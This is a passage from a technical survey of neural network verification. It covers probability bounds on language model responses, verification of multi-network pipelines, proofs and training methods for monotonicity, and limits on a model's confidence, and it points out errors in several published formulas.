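- **A German–English translation model** violated the limit easily. Even random replacement of words turned a six-token sequence into an output of 312 tokens. When the attacker could replace every word, the gradient search found outputs of more than 100 tokens about 1,000 times as often as random replacement did. Many of these outputs repeated one or a few words over and over.

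### Bounds on a language model's responses

The whole-number encoding is far from able to handle large language models, which also often choose tokens at random instead of greedily. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves a different kind of property, a bound on the probability that the response to a fixed prompt passes a given test. The test can be any deterministic program that reads the finished response, such as a check for leaked private data.

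The method builds a tree of possible responses. One run of the model on an unfinished response gives the exact probability of every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that branch. The method always takes the most probable unresolved branch and either extends it or, if it is finished, applies the test. At any moment, the total probability of the responses that have passed is a lower bound on the probability of passing, and adding the unresolved probability gives an upper bound. For example, if the responses that passed have a total probability of 0.55, those that failed have 0.05, and the remaining 0.40 is unresolved, the true probability of passing is between 0.55 and 0.95.

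These bounds multiply many more probabilities than the digit sums do, but they need no relaxation because the prompt is fixed and every factor is a known number. The drawback is that the proof covers only that exact prompt, not a rewording of it.

Proving that a prompt is risky is much easier than proving that it is safe. If a prompt must pass with a probability of at least 99%, the example above already fails, because its upper bound is 95%. A proof of safety would have to account for at least 99% of the probability, which is divided among a great many possible responses when responses are long. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of only about 0.003%. The main results are therefore about identifying risky prompts. On tests for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic language, with five models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, the method identified up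 to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sound method based on sampling, and needed fewer runs of the model.

Wadhwa and colleagues also sampled adversarial prompts from a distribution and checked each one. For every model and task, at least 42% of that distribution was risky, with 95% confidence. An output-length limit would fit this method well, because a partial response that has exceeded the limit fails however it continues.

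### Pipelines of several networks

The digit sum uses the same network several times. Other systems combine different networks, and Manginas and colleagues tested one from driving. One network looks at a dashcam image and estimates the probabilities of a red light and of a stopped car ahead. The other looks at the same image and chooses between braking and accelerating. The specification is that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that the outputs satisfy it is

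$$p_{\text{brake}} + (1-p_{\text{red}})(1-p_{\text{car}})\,p_{\text{accelerate}},$$

and this must stay above 0.5 for all small changes to the image.

Interval arithmetic can lose a lot of precision even in this short formula. Suppose $p_{\text{brake}}$ may be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, so that $p_{\text{accelerate}}$ lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and the other two probabilities are at most 0.1. Taking the worst value of each gives $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.424$, and the proof fails. But $p_{\text{brake}}$ and $p_{\text{accelerate}}$ always add up to 1, so when $p_{\text{brake}}$ is 0.1, $p_{\text{accelerate}}$ is 0.9, and the true minimum is 0.829. Solving the formula exactly over the four intervals would also give 0.424, because the intervals do not include the constraint that these two probabilities add up to 1.

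The images had 230,400 input values, and each check took about 0.09 seconds. The verifier proved the specification for 96.82% of the test images at a radius of 0.00001, 82.64% at 0.0001, 6.21% at 0.0005 and none at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record is about 0.004, so even the largest of these radii is too small to matter in practice. Manginas and colleagues expect tighter bounds and certified training to help. The specification also compares the two networks only with each other, not with the road, so it holds if one network misses a red light and the other accelerates, because those outputs are consistent.

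Complete verifiers have difficulty with pipelines too. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes software that translates one specification for several verifiers. In a test that fed one network's output into the next, one verifier rejected the property, most likely because it had found a counterexample, and two others reached the one-hour limit. In a second test, which compared the outputs of two networks, every verifier ran out of time.

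Until recently, VNN-LIB, the standard language that most verifiers read, could not express these problems. It assumed a single network with one input and one output, so researchers first had to merge several networks into one file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that merging prevents a verifier from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, and that the merged file is not what runs in the finished system. The new version of the language lets a specification name several networks and state that two of them are equal. The digit sum fits this format if softmax is part of the network, since the language includes multiplication but not exponentials.

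One can prove a property of each part of a pipeline and combine the results by logic, instead of pushing bounds through the whole pipeline. The GitHub test combined separate time steps in a similar way. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, 2026) does this with specialised solvers for the networks and a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, for the rest of the system. Its main example is a proof that a medical device with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time. Unrolling the time steps could not establish this, because each additional step would make the verification problem larger.

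## Monotonicity

A network is monotonic in an input if raising that input, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the output. For example, a model that predicts an aircraft's braking distance should be monotonic in its speed at touchdown, because a faster aircraft needs more runway. Wurm (2026) notes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises.

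Usually the requirement applies to only some of the inputs. Write $s$ for these inputs and $r$ for the rest. The specification is then

$$f(s,r) \le f(s',r) \quad \text{for all } r \text{ and all } s \le s',$$

where $s \le s'$ means that no coordinate of $s$ is larger than the same coordinate of $s'$.

### Two linked copies of one network

The specification compares two outputs of the same network, so bounding one output is not enough. One solution is to put two copies of the network side by side and treat them as a single larger network. The digit sum also used one network twice, but its two images were unrelated. Here the inputs of the two copies are closely related, and the proof depends on that relation. A small network shows why:

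$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x - \tfrac12\right), \qquad x \in [0,1].$$

The slope of $f$ is 2 up to $x = 1/2$ and 1 after that, so $f$ is monotonic. A verifier has to show that $f(x) - f(x')$ is never positive when $x \le x'$.

Suppose a verifier bounds the two copies of the network separately. Each output lies between 0 and 1.5, so the upper bound on their difference is 1.5 and the proof fails. These ranges are exact, so a tighter relaxation of either copy would not help. The bound comes from $x=1$ and $x'=0$, a pair that the condition $x \le x'$ excludes.

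Adding that condition lowers the bound, but not to zero. Write $a$ and $a'$ for the outputs of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\frac12)$ in the two copies. At $x = x' = 1/2$, the triangle relaxation allows $a=0$ and $a'=1/4$, a difference of $1/4$. The two copies have the same input there, so $a$ and $a'$ should be equal, but the relaxation has no constraint relating them.

The proof succeeds if the verifier also links the neurons. The slope of a ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so $0 \le a'-a \le x'-x$, and therefore

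$$f(x) - f(x') = -2(x'-x) + (a'-a) \le -(x'-x) \le 0.$$

Monotonicity is hard to prove with relaxations because it never holds with a margin. The two inputs may be equal, in which case their outputs differ by exactly zero, so any looseness in the bound at such a pair makes the proof fail. Splitting on the signs of the neurons would also complete the proof in this example.

The other approach checks the sign of the derivative, which requires only one copy of the network. The slope of the small network is $2 - t$, where $t$ is the slope of the second ReLU, either 0 or 1. Interval arithmetic puts $2-t$ in $[1,2]$, which immediately proves the property with a margin of 1. A ReLU network has no derivative at its kinks, but it is continuous, so it is enough that the slope is never negative between them. This approach works only for inputs that vary continuously. Its bounds can also be loose in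 deeper networks, where the slope combines many ReLU slopes that depend on one another.

Wurm shows that checking monotonicity of a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, like checking ordinary robustness. It is easy to check a counterexample once someone has found it, but no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof starts from a logical formula and builds a network $g$, with outputs between 0 and 1, that is zero everywhere exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. It then adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1 and considers

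$$\mathrm{ReLU}(g(z) - t).$$

If $g(z) = 0.7$ for some $z$, the output falls from 0.7 to 0 as $t$ rises from 0 to 0.7, so the network is not monotonic in $t$. If $g$ is zero everywhere, the output is always 0 and the network is monotonic. A fast test for monotonicity would therefore also be a fast test for whether a given formula can be satisfied.

Earlier work on extracting rules from networks had already established this result for ReLU networks. Wurm's construction extends it to sigmoid networks, where the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. Wurm sees this as the reason existing checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or are incomplete.

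### What DeepMind formulated and what it tested

In their 2018 paper on the dual method, Dvijotham and colleagues specify monotonicity by comparing larger inputs with only one fixed input $x_0$. One copy of the network is enough because $f(x_0)$ is a known number, but full monotonicity requires the same proof for every possible $x_0$. The dual method also needs upper limits on $x$. The paper's experiments cover image classification, the GitHub forecasts and the digit sums, but not monotonicity.

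A second paper from the same year gives a probabilistic version. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, study neural processes, which are networks that take a few points of an unknown function and sample whole functions that might fit them. The randomness comes from a vector $z$ of independent standard normal numbers. Drawing $z$ once determines a complete function $f(\cdot, z)$. Very large values of $z$ can produce nonsense, but they are so unlikely that requiring every sampled function to be monotonic would be too strict. The specification therefore allows a small probability of failure $\epsilon$:

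$$P\big(f(x_1,z) - f(x_2,z) \ge 0\big) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } x_1 \le x_2.$$

No model can satisfy this condition as printed for any $\epsilon$ below 1. The two inputs may be equal, and then the difference is always zero and the probability is 1. Replacing $\ge 0$ with $> 0$ fixes the problem.

To bound such a probability, write the violation as $c^T f(x,z) + d$, a weighted sum of outputs plus a constant. First choose a box $[\alpha,\beta]$ that very probably contains $z$. Bound propagation then gives limits for every neuron that are valid as long as $z$ stays in the box. Next apply the dual method, but leave $z$ as a symbol instead of maximising over it. Since $z$ enters the network only through a weighted sum in the first layer, the resulting upper bound is linear in $z$:

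$$c^T f(x,z) + d \;\le\; g + \nu^T z \quad \text{for all } x \in S \text{ and } z \in [\alpha,\beta].$$

The number $g$ and the vector $\nu$ depend on the dual variables, and $g$ also depends on the box. A violation can occur only if $z$ is outside the box or $\nu^T z \ge -g$. A weighted sum of independent standard normal numbers is itself normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\|\nu\|$. Adding the probabilities of the two events gives

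$$P(\text{violation}) \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\|\nu\|}\right) + P\big(z \notin [\alpha,\beta]\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For example, suppose that $g = -3$, $\|\nu\| = 1$, and $z$ has ten coordinates with limits of $-4$ and 4. The two terms are then 0.135% and 0.063%, so the probability of a violation is at most 0.2%. A wider box reduces the second term but loosens the limits on the neurons, which increases $g$. Dvijotham and colleagues choose the box and the dual variables together by gradient descent, and any choice gives a valid bound.

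The linear bound is stronger than the specification requires. The specification limits the probability of failure at each $x$ separately, so most sampled functions could still fail somewhere if they fail at different inputs. The linear bound holds for all $x$ in the input set at once, so if the probability bound is 1%, at least 99% of the sampled functions satisfy the constraint on the whole set.

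However, the bound cannot prove monotonicity for all pairs. If the input set includes pairs with $x_1 = x_2$, where the difference is zero, $g + \nu^T z$ cannot be negative anywhere in the box. The probability bound is then at least 1, which is useless. A proof would need a minimum gap between the two inputs.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested something simpler in their experiment. They trained a neural process on cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability that a random quantity is at most $x$ and so never decrease. Its decoder, the part that produces the function values, had three hidden layers of 64 neurons. They gave the neural process some points of a new distribution function, divided the inputs into intervals of width 0.02, and calculated an upper and a lower limit on the output for each interval, each of which held with a probability of at least 99%. Both limits rose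 from left to right, as expected for a distribution function.

Rising limits are much weaker evidence than a proof for all pairs. If the limits are 0.50 and 0.60 on one interval and 0.52 and 0.62 on the next, a sampled function can still fall from 0.60 to 0.52. It can also decrease within an interval. The limits prove an increase only between intervals far enough apart that the lower limit of the later one exceeds the upper limit of the earlier one. Even then, the increase is guaranteed only with a probability of at least 98%, because either limit may fail. A verifier loses the same information when it bounds two copies of a network separately.

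The paper also proposes a specification for convexity, but the printed inequality describes concavity. It requires that, with high probability,

$$\frac{f(x_1,z) + f(x_2,z)}{2} \le f\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}, z\right).$$

The convex function $x^2$ violates this inequality at 0 and 1, where the left-hand side is $1/2$ and the right-hand side is $1/4$. Reversing the inequality gives convexity, and the method handles both equally well. Later work applied probabilistic specifications to a model's confidence.

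### Deleting words from a text

In another DeepMind project, *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions* (2020), Welbl, Huang and colleagues tested a property similar to monotonicity on text. Their classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Deleting words from the premise removes information, so it should not make the classifier more confident. But for 20% of the test pairs in SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, they could delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the classifier's confidence.

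Their specification is that

$$P(\hat y \mid x') \le P(\hat y \mid x)$$

for every $x'$ that results from deleting words from $x$, where $\hat y$ is the label predicted for the full text. The right-hand side is a known number, so one copy of the network is enough. The input set is finite but can be enormous, because a premise of $L$ words has about $2^L$ shortened versions. The specification compares each of them only with the full text. A stricter version would require confidence to fall, or at least not rise, with each further deletion.

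The verifier uses interval bounds, but the classifier's attention layer needs separate treatment. This layer represents each word as a vector and computes weighted averages of these vectors, with weights that add up to 1. Deleting a word rescales the remaining weights. For example, if three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first changes the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. For single deletions, Welbl and colleagues calculate every case exactly and take the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. For any combination of deletions, each coordinate of the average stays between that coordinate's smallest and largest values among the original word vectors. The verifier then uses interval arithmetic to carry these limits through the remaining layers.

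The table shows results for SNLI. Every share counts only texts that the classifier labelled correctly. For texts of up to 12 tokens, Welbl and colleagues also checked every possible deletion, which gives the true share.

| Training method | Accuracy | Proved, all texts | Proved, short texts | True share, short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.22% | 2.83% | 4.34% | 5.13% |
| On violations found by a search | 76.09% | 5.48% | 5.13% | 31.90% |
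| To reduce the proven bound | 75.51% | 18.36% | 19.29% | 20.68% |

On short texts, the interval bounds lose only 1.4 percentage points for the network in the last row but almost 27 for the one in the middle row. For these texts, the network in the last row therefore has a much better verification bound, and would be chosen on that basis, even though the one in the middle row satisfies the specification more often.

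Verifying 300 texts took 3 seconds, compared with 45,674 seconds for an exhaustive search capped at 200,000 versions of each text. But certified training can reduce accuracy. On MNLI, a more varied dataset with longer premises, it raised the proved share from 7.77% to 17.44% but lowered accuracy from 60.00% to 44.95%.

The specification may not be right for every text, because deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence and deleting "somewhat" can make a claim stronger. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge exceptions like the "somewhat" example but say that they are very rare in their datasets.

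A more serious problem is that a classifier that ignores the premise always passes, because deleting premise words never changes its output and so never raises its confidence. Yet the specification was meant to exclude classifiers that ignore most of the premise. If the three labels are equally common, a classifier that always gives the same answer with the same confidence has a proved share of about 33%, higher than any in the table. A useful test would also require that deleting the words that matter lowers the classifier's confidence.

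### Networks that are monotonic by construction

The easiest way to guarantee monotonicity is to give a network only non-negative weights and activation functions that never decrease. Every layer then preserves the order of its inputs, so the whole network does too. This guarantee holds for all inputs and needs no solver. If the network has to be monotonic in only some of its inputs, the constraint applies only to the paths that start from those inputs.

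However, such networks cannot represent many monotonic functions. With ReLU they are always convex, so their slope never decreases. The slope of the small network above falls from 2 to 1, so no ReLU network with non-negative weights can match it. Even the closest convex function differs from it by 0.125 somewhere on $[0,1]$.

Min-max networks remove this restriction by taking minima and maxima of increasing linear functions. For example, the small network computes the smaller of $2x$ and $x + 1/2$. Min-max networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function, but they often perform poorly in practice. Deep lattice networks instead interpolate between entries in tables of values. A table is monotonic if its neighbouring entries are in the right order. However, these networks need many parameters.

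*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) introduces a recent design of this kind, Max-Monotone Networks, which take the minimum over several branches. Each branch reduces the inputs to one number and passes it through a small network with non-negative weights. These networks can also approximate any monotonic function. The paper uses them to learn barrier certificates, functions that can prove a system never reaches an unsafe state.

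Monotonicity can also make other specifications easier to check. If a function increases with some inputs and decreases with the others, its minimum and maximum over a box of inputs are at two opposite corners, so two runs of the network give its exact range. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) trains networks with a more general form of this property, so that a verifier does not need to propagate sets of values through the layers.

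### Certifying an ordinary network

Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, leave the weights unrestricted and check the derivative after training. For a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^T x + b_i)$, the slope with respect to input $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = \sum_i a_i\, w_{i\ell}\, z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is active and 0 if it is not. If $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the limits on the neuron's input, two linear constraints connect $z_i$ to $x$:

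$$w_i^T x + b_i \le u_i z_i, \qquad w_i^T x + b_i \ge l_i (1 - z_i).$$

A positive input forces $z_i = 1$, and a negative one forces $z_i = 0$. A mixed-integer solver then minimises the slope over the whole input range. If the minimum is not negative, the network is monotonic in input $\ell$. The solver can stop early once it proves the minimum is at least zero.

The minimum can be negative even when the network satisfies the specification. For example, the function $x - 0.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\frac12) + 0.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\frac12 - x)$ has a slope of 0.25 everywhere. At $x = 1/2$, both ReLUs have an input of exactly zero, and the constraints allow the solver to treat both as active. It then calculates a slope of $-0.5$, which the function never has. Such coincidences should be rare in trained networks.

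Liu and colleagues divide a deep network into two-layer blocks and certify each block separately to limit the number of cases. If every block is monotonic, so is the whole network. The reverse is not true, because two decreasing blocks in a row make an increasing function. They therefore train every block to be monotonic by adding a penalty for negative slopes at 1,024 random points per training step. If the network fails the check, they multiply the penalty's weight by ten and retrain.

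The basic penalty always left slopes slightly below zero, so they added a small positive constant $b$. As printed, the revised penalty is $\max(b, -\partial f/\partial x_\ell)^2$, which does not discourage slopes between $-b$ and 0. They probably intended $\max(0, b - \partial f/\partial x_\ell)^2$, which penalizes slopes below $b$.

They tested the method on predictions of reoffending (COMPAS), loan defaults, blog comments and chest disease. The blog column shows prediction error, so lower is better, and the others show accuracy.

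| Method | COMPAS | Loans | Blog error | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified blocks | 68.8% | 65.2% | 0.158 | 66.3% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 0.161 | 65.4% |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 0.163 | 64.3% |
| Non-negative weights | 67.3% | 65.1% | 0.168 | 64.7% |

The certified networks were the most accurate on all four tasks and had 26% to 72% fewer parameters than the lattice networks. But the differences in accuracy were small. On loans the lead was 0.1 percentage points, no larger than the variation between runs. On chest X-rays the lead depended on also training the part of the network that processes the images, which the lattice method could not do. Without that training, the certified network's accuracy was 62.3%, lower than any other method's.

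Checking the signs of the weights alone could not have certified one of the certified networks, because 42,972 of 100,000 paths from its monotonic inputs to the output had a negative product of weights. Certifying a block with 100 hidden neurons took less than 4 seconds on a machine with 48 processor cores, but Liu and colleagues consider an exact solution impractical for around 1,000 neurons.

Bound propagation is a faster but incomplete alternative. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the derivative. The chain rule repeatedly multiplies a slope $J$ from later layers by the slope of a ReLU. If the sign of the ReLU's input is unknown, the product can be anything between 0 and $J$. When the sign of $J$ was also unknown, an earlier method, RecurJac, bounded the product by two constants. Shi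 and colleagues bound it by two linear functions of $J$, which preserves some of its dependence on $J$.

The method was tested on a network that predicts whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, the test varied one feature over its full range and kept the others fixed.

| Feature | Proved increasing, RecurJac | Proved increasing, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
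| Education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours per week | 95% | 98% |

The paper reports no search for counterexamples, so the low figures could reflect either loose bounds or a network that is not monotonic. Each proof also covers only one person and one feature, so it can miss violations. Liu and colleagues describe a network trained on COMPAS whose risk score rose with each of four features when they varied one at a time from a particular person's values, but changing several features together revealed a violation.

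### Correcting the predictions

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, guarantee monotonic predictions without requiring the network itself to be monotonic. They replace each prediction with the highest value that the network gives to any input with equal or lower monotonic features:

$$f^{u}(s,r) = \max_{s' \le s} f(s', r).$$

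Suppose a network predicts prices of 200, 250, 230 and 300 for houses with two to five rooms. The corrected predictions are 200, 250, 250 and 300. They never fall as $s$ rises, because a larger $s$ only adds values from which the maximum is taken. A lower version takes the minimum over all $s' \ge s$ and gives 200, 230, 230 and 300. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever version fits the training data better.

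With several monotonic features, the search must vary all of them together. Correcting for each feature separately and taking the highest result does not guarantee monotonicity. The solver must also find the exact maximum, because if it stops too early for a larger input, the corrected prediction may be lower than for a smaller one. In the dual method, a poor search still gives a valid bound.

Each prediction now requires a solver, but one of the two inputs is fixed, which makes the problem much easier than verification. On a dataset of car fuel consumption, a prediction took a few seconds, while finding the worst violating pair for a single feature took 48 minutes. The time per prediction grows with the size of the network, so the method suits loan decisions better than fast control systems.

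Sivaraman and colleagues also use the counterexamples for training. For each training point, they find the worst violations above and below it. In regression tasks, they relabel all three points with the average of the network's predictions. In classification tasks, they give the counterexamples the label of the original point. Retraining reduced the number of counterexamples on test data by 62% on average, but usually not to zero, so the correction was still necessary. They call the combination of retraining and correction COMET. In the table, the first two columns show prediction error and the last shows accuracy.

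| Method | Fuel consumption | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no guarantee | 9.33 | 14.37 | 85% |
| COMET | 8.81 | 11.07 | 86% |
| Deep lattice network | 13.34 | 12.06 | 86% |
| Min-max network | 10.14 | 25.89 | 75% |

COMET guarantees monotonicity and, on these tasks, predicts slightly better than the ordinary network. The relative performance of the older designs varies a lot. Min-max networks did almost as well as lattice networks in the tests by Liu and colleagues but much worse here on house prices and heart disease. Neither paper compares certified blocks with COMET, so it isn't clear which is more accurate. The main practical difference is that certified blocks need the solver only before deployment, whereas COMET needs it for every prediction.

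### Braking distance and remaining engine life

Airbus has studied monotonicity for networks that estimate braking distance. Ducoffe (2022) explains in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* that the approved physics models need too much memory and computing power to run on board. A small surrogate network could replace them if its developers can show that it behaves properly.

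*Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs* and Vidot's doctoral thesis written with Airbus, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique* (2022), present a method for such a surrogate. In the thesis, the monotonic inputs take only discrete values, as the condition of a brake might. The network has no derivative with respect to such an input, so the method compares outputs using mixed-integer programming.

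The method gives lower and upper bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails, rather than a yes or no. It repeatedly divides the space into smaller parts. If parts known to violate the property throughout make up 10% of the space, and undecided parts make up another 10%, the share is between 10% and 20%. Splitting the undecided parts narrows this range. The result is useful even for a network that is not fully monotonic, because the aircraft could use another method instead of the network in regions where the property may fail.

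Monotonicity does not limit the size of an error. For example, a network that always predicts a braking distance of one metre is monotonic but extremely dangerous. Underestimating the distance is the worst mistake, so Ducoffe also looks for guarantees that the surrogate overestimates it. A later talk at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, uses the same application to explain how to verify hypersafety properties, which compare several runs of a program and include monotonicity.

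The aerospace company Collins contributed a similar problem to the annual verification competition. Its three convolutional networks predict the remaining useful life of a component such as a bearing, a pump or an aircraft engine. They were part of *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022), and Ladner and colleagues still include them in 2026. The monotonicity tasks start from a given input and consider shifts of 5% to 20%. A proof therefore covers only comparisons with that input, as in the 2018 DeepMind formulation. The new version of VNN-LIB could express monotonicity over the whole input range.

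## Limits on a model's confidence

A classifier's softmax probabilities across its labels always add up to 1, even when an image fits none of those labels. A digit classifier must still label the letter A as a digit, and it may do so with high confidence. Some specifications limit a model's confidence on inputs that give little evidence for any one label, whereas the text deletion test limited how confidence could change when words were removed.

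### A minimum entropy

Qin and colleagues describe one such specification in an appendix to their 2019 paper. It uses the entropy of the prediction,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the softmax probability of label $i$. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and about 2.3 when ten labels share it equally. The specification requires $H \ge E$ throughout a norm ball, with $E = 0.1$. This is a mild requirement. A prediction whose highest probability is 97.9% or less always meets it, and one above 98.7% never does. In between, it depends on how the other labels share the rest.

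To get a form that a verifier can relax, write $S = \sum_j e^{y_j}$, so that $\ln p_i = y_i - \ln S$. The specification becomes $E + \sum_i p_i y_i - \ln S \le 0$, and multiplying by $S$ gives

$$\sum_i (E + y_i)\,e^{y_i} - S \ln S \le 0.$$

The paper's version ends in $\ln S$ where it should end in $S \ln S$. If there are two labels and both logits are 2, each label has a probability of 50% and the entropy is 0.69, well above the minimum. The correct expression equals $-8.8$, but the printed one equals 28.3, which would count as a violation. The printed relaxation also has a sum of logits where it should have a sum of exponentials. The paper does not show whether the code contained the same mistakes, so its results need some caution.

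In the corrected form, the term $-S \ln S$ is concave and needs no relaxation. The verifier encloses each exponential between a chord and tangents, as for semantic distance, and then uses McCormick inequalities to bound the product of $y_i$ and $e^{y_i}$. Bounding the products this way loses a lot of precision. Suppose a network always gives its two labels the same logit $t$, somewhere between 0 and 2. At $t=1$ the product is 2.72, but the inequalities allow values up to 4.44. The left-hand side can then be 0.21 instead of $-3.2$, and the proof fails even though the entropy is always 0.69.

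Qin and colleagues tested the specification on the same digit classifier they had used for sums. The gap between the adversarial and verification bounds was 19.9 percentage points at a radius of 2/255 and about 44 points at 6/255. Both gaps are much wider than those for sums of two digits.

A limit on the highest probability is easier to verify than a minimum entropy. The requirement that label $i$ never exceed a probability $c$ is

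$$(1-c)\,e^{y_i} - c \sum_{j \ne i} e^{y_j} \le 0,$$

which has no products and the same form as the semantic distance specification. Proving it for every label with $c = 97.9\%$ also guarantees an entropy of at least 0.1, and in the example with equal logits the proof succeeds. Later DeepMind work used limits of this kind and applied them to unfamiliar images. For a clearly written digit, 99% confidence may be entirely reasonable.

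### Averages over random networks and random noise

*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) extended verification to predictions that involve chance. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value. A dropout network randomly switches off some of its neurons on each run. Both average their softmax probabilities over many random draws, so their confidence falls when the draws disagree. Inputs can be random too, for example because of sensor noise.

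The specification for unfamiliar images is that, for every label $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{softmax}(y)_i\big] \le p_{\max}$$

for every input distribution in a stated set. An ordinary norm ball is a special case, in which each distribution puts all its probability on one point.

A verifier that treated each random choice as if an attacker had made it would be sound but far too pessimistic, because it would ignore the probabilities. Suppose a dropout network gives a label a probability of 99% on one draw in a hundred and 20% on all the others. Its average confidence in that label is 20.8%, but the worst case is 99%.

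### Multipliers that are functions

The linear dual method assigns a number to each layer equation. With random layers, the equation between two layers relates probability distributions, so Berrada and colleagues assign a function instead and call the result the functional Lagrangian.

The idea is easiest to see with one random layer. Let $X_0$ be the input, with a distribution $p_0$ from some set $\mathcal{P}_0$, and let $X_1$ be the layer's output. The aim is an upper bound on the average of some function $c(X_1)$. For any function $\lambda$,

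$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[c(X_1)] &= \mathbb{E}[c(X_1) - \lambda(X_1)] + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(X_1)] \\
&\le \max_{x_1} \big(c(x_1) - \lambda(x_1)\big) + \max_{p_0 \in \mathcal{P}_0} \mathbb{E}_{X_0 \sim p_0}\big[\mathbb{E}[\lambda(X_1) \mid X_0]\big].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line adds and subtracts the same quantity. The second replaces averages with maxima, which cannot be smaller. The bound is therefore valid for every $\lambda$, just as every choice of numbers gave a valid bound in the linear dual.

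Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the pessimistic worst case over $x_1$. Setting $\lambda = c$ makes the first term zero and the second exactly the quantity of interest, so the bound is exact. With $K$ layers, the best function at each layer is the expected final value of $c$ given the activations there:

$$\lambda_K^*(x) = c(x), \qquad \lambda_k^*(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_{k+1}^*(X_{k+1}) \mid X_k = x\big].$$

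This exactness result applies only when the specification limits an expected value. Computing the best functions is as hard as solving the original problem, so in practice Berrada and colleagues choose a simple family of functions and improve their coefficients by gradient descent. For ordinary networks, linear functions reproduce the 2018 dual method.

The paper illustrates the method with an input $X_0$ that lies in $[-1,1]$ and has mean 0 and variance 1. These conditions force it to be $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. $X_1$ then follows a normal distribution with mean $X_0^2 = 1$ and variance 1, truncated to $[0,1]$. The task is to bound the average of $e^{-X_1}$. Looking only at the worst case, $X_1 = 0$, gives a bound of 1. The paper improves it with $\lambda(x) = \theta x$. Taking the mean of $X_1$ to be 1, the bound is

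$$\max_{0 \le x \le 1} \big(e^{-x} - \theta x\big) + \theta.$$

At $\theta = -0.632$, the bracket equals 1 at both ends of the interval and is less than 1 in between, so the bound is $1 - 0.632 \approx 0.37$.

However, truncation lowers the mean of $X_1$ from 1 to 0.54, so the last term should be $0.54\,\theta$, which gives a bound of 0.66. The true average is $e^{-1/2} \approx 0.61$, so 0.37 is too low to be a valid bound for the example as stated. This does not affect the theorem, and using $\lambda(x) = e^{-x}$ gives 0.61 exactly.

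### Solving the softmax step exactly

With linear multipliers, most of the maximisations have simple formulas. The last layer is harder because it contains the softmax. The verifier has to find

$$\max_{l \le y \le u} \; \sum_i \mu_i\,\mathrm{softmax}(y)_i - \sum_i \lambda_i y_i,$$

where $\mu$ selects the label whose probability is in question.

At the maximum, each logit is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or strictly in between. For a logit in between, the derivative must be zero, so

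$$p_i\,(\mu_i - \kappa) = \lambda_i, \qquad \text{where } \kappa = \sum_j \mu_j p_j.$$

The single number $\kappa$ therefore determines the probabilities of all the free labels. Substituting these probabilities back gives a polynomial equation for $\kappa$ with a limited number of solutions. The algorithm checks these solutions for every combination of limits and keeps the best.

With $n$ labels there are $3^n$ combinations. Ten labels give 59,049, which Berrada and colleagues could process in milliseconds on a cluster. A hundred labels would give about $5 \times 10^{47}$. The number of combinations does not depend on the network's size, so the method suits large networks with few labels.

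The polynomial in the paper contains the factor $\mu_i(1-r)$, but the preceding equations give $\mu_i - r$, where $r$ is the weighted average of $\mu$ over the labels at their limits. The difference matters when the selected label is at a limit. If the software has the same error, it could miss the true maximum and return a bound that is too low.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

A simple detector flags an image as unfamiliar if the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, is below a threshold. Researchers often measure such detectors by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random familiar image receives a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 100%, and random scores give 50%.

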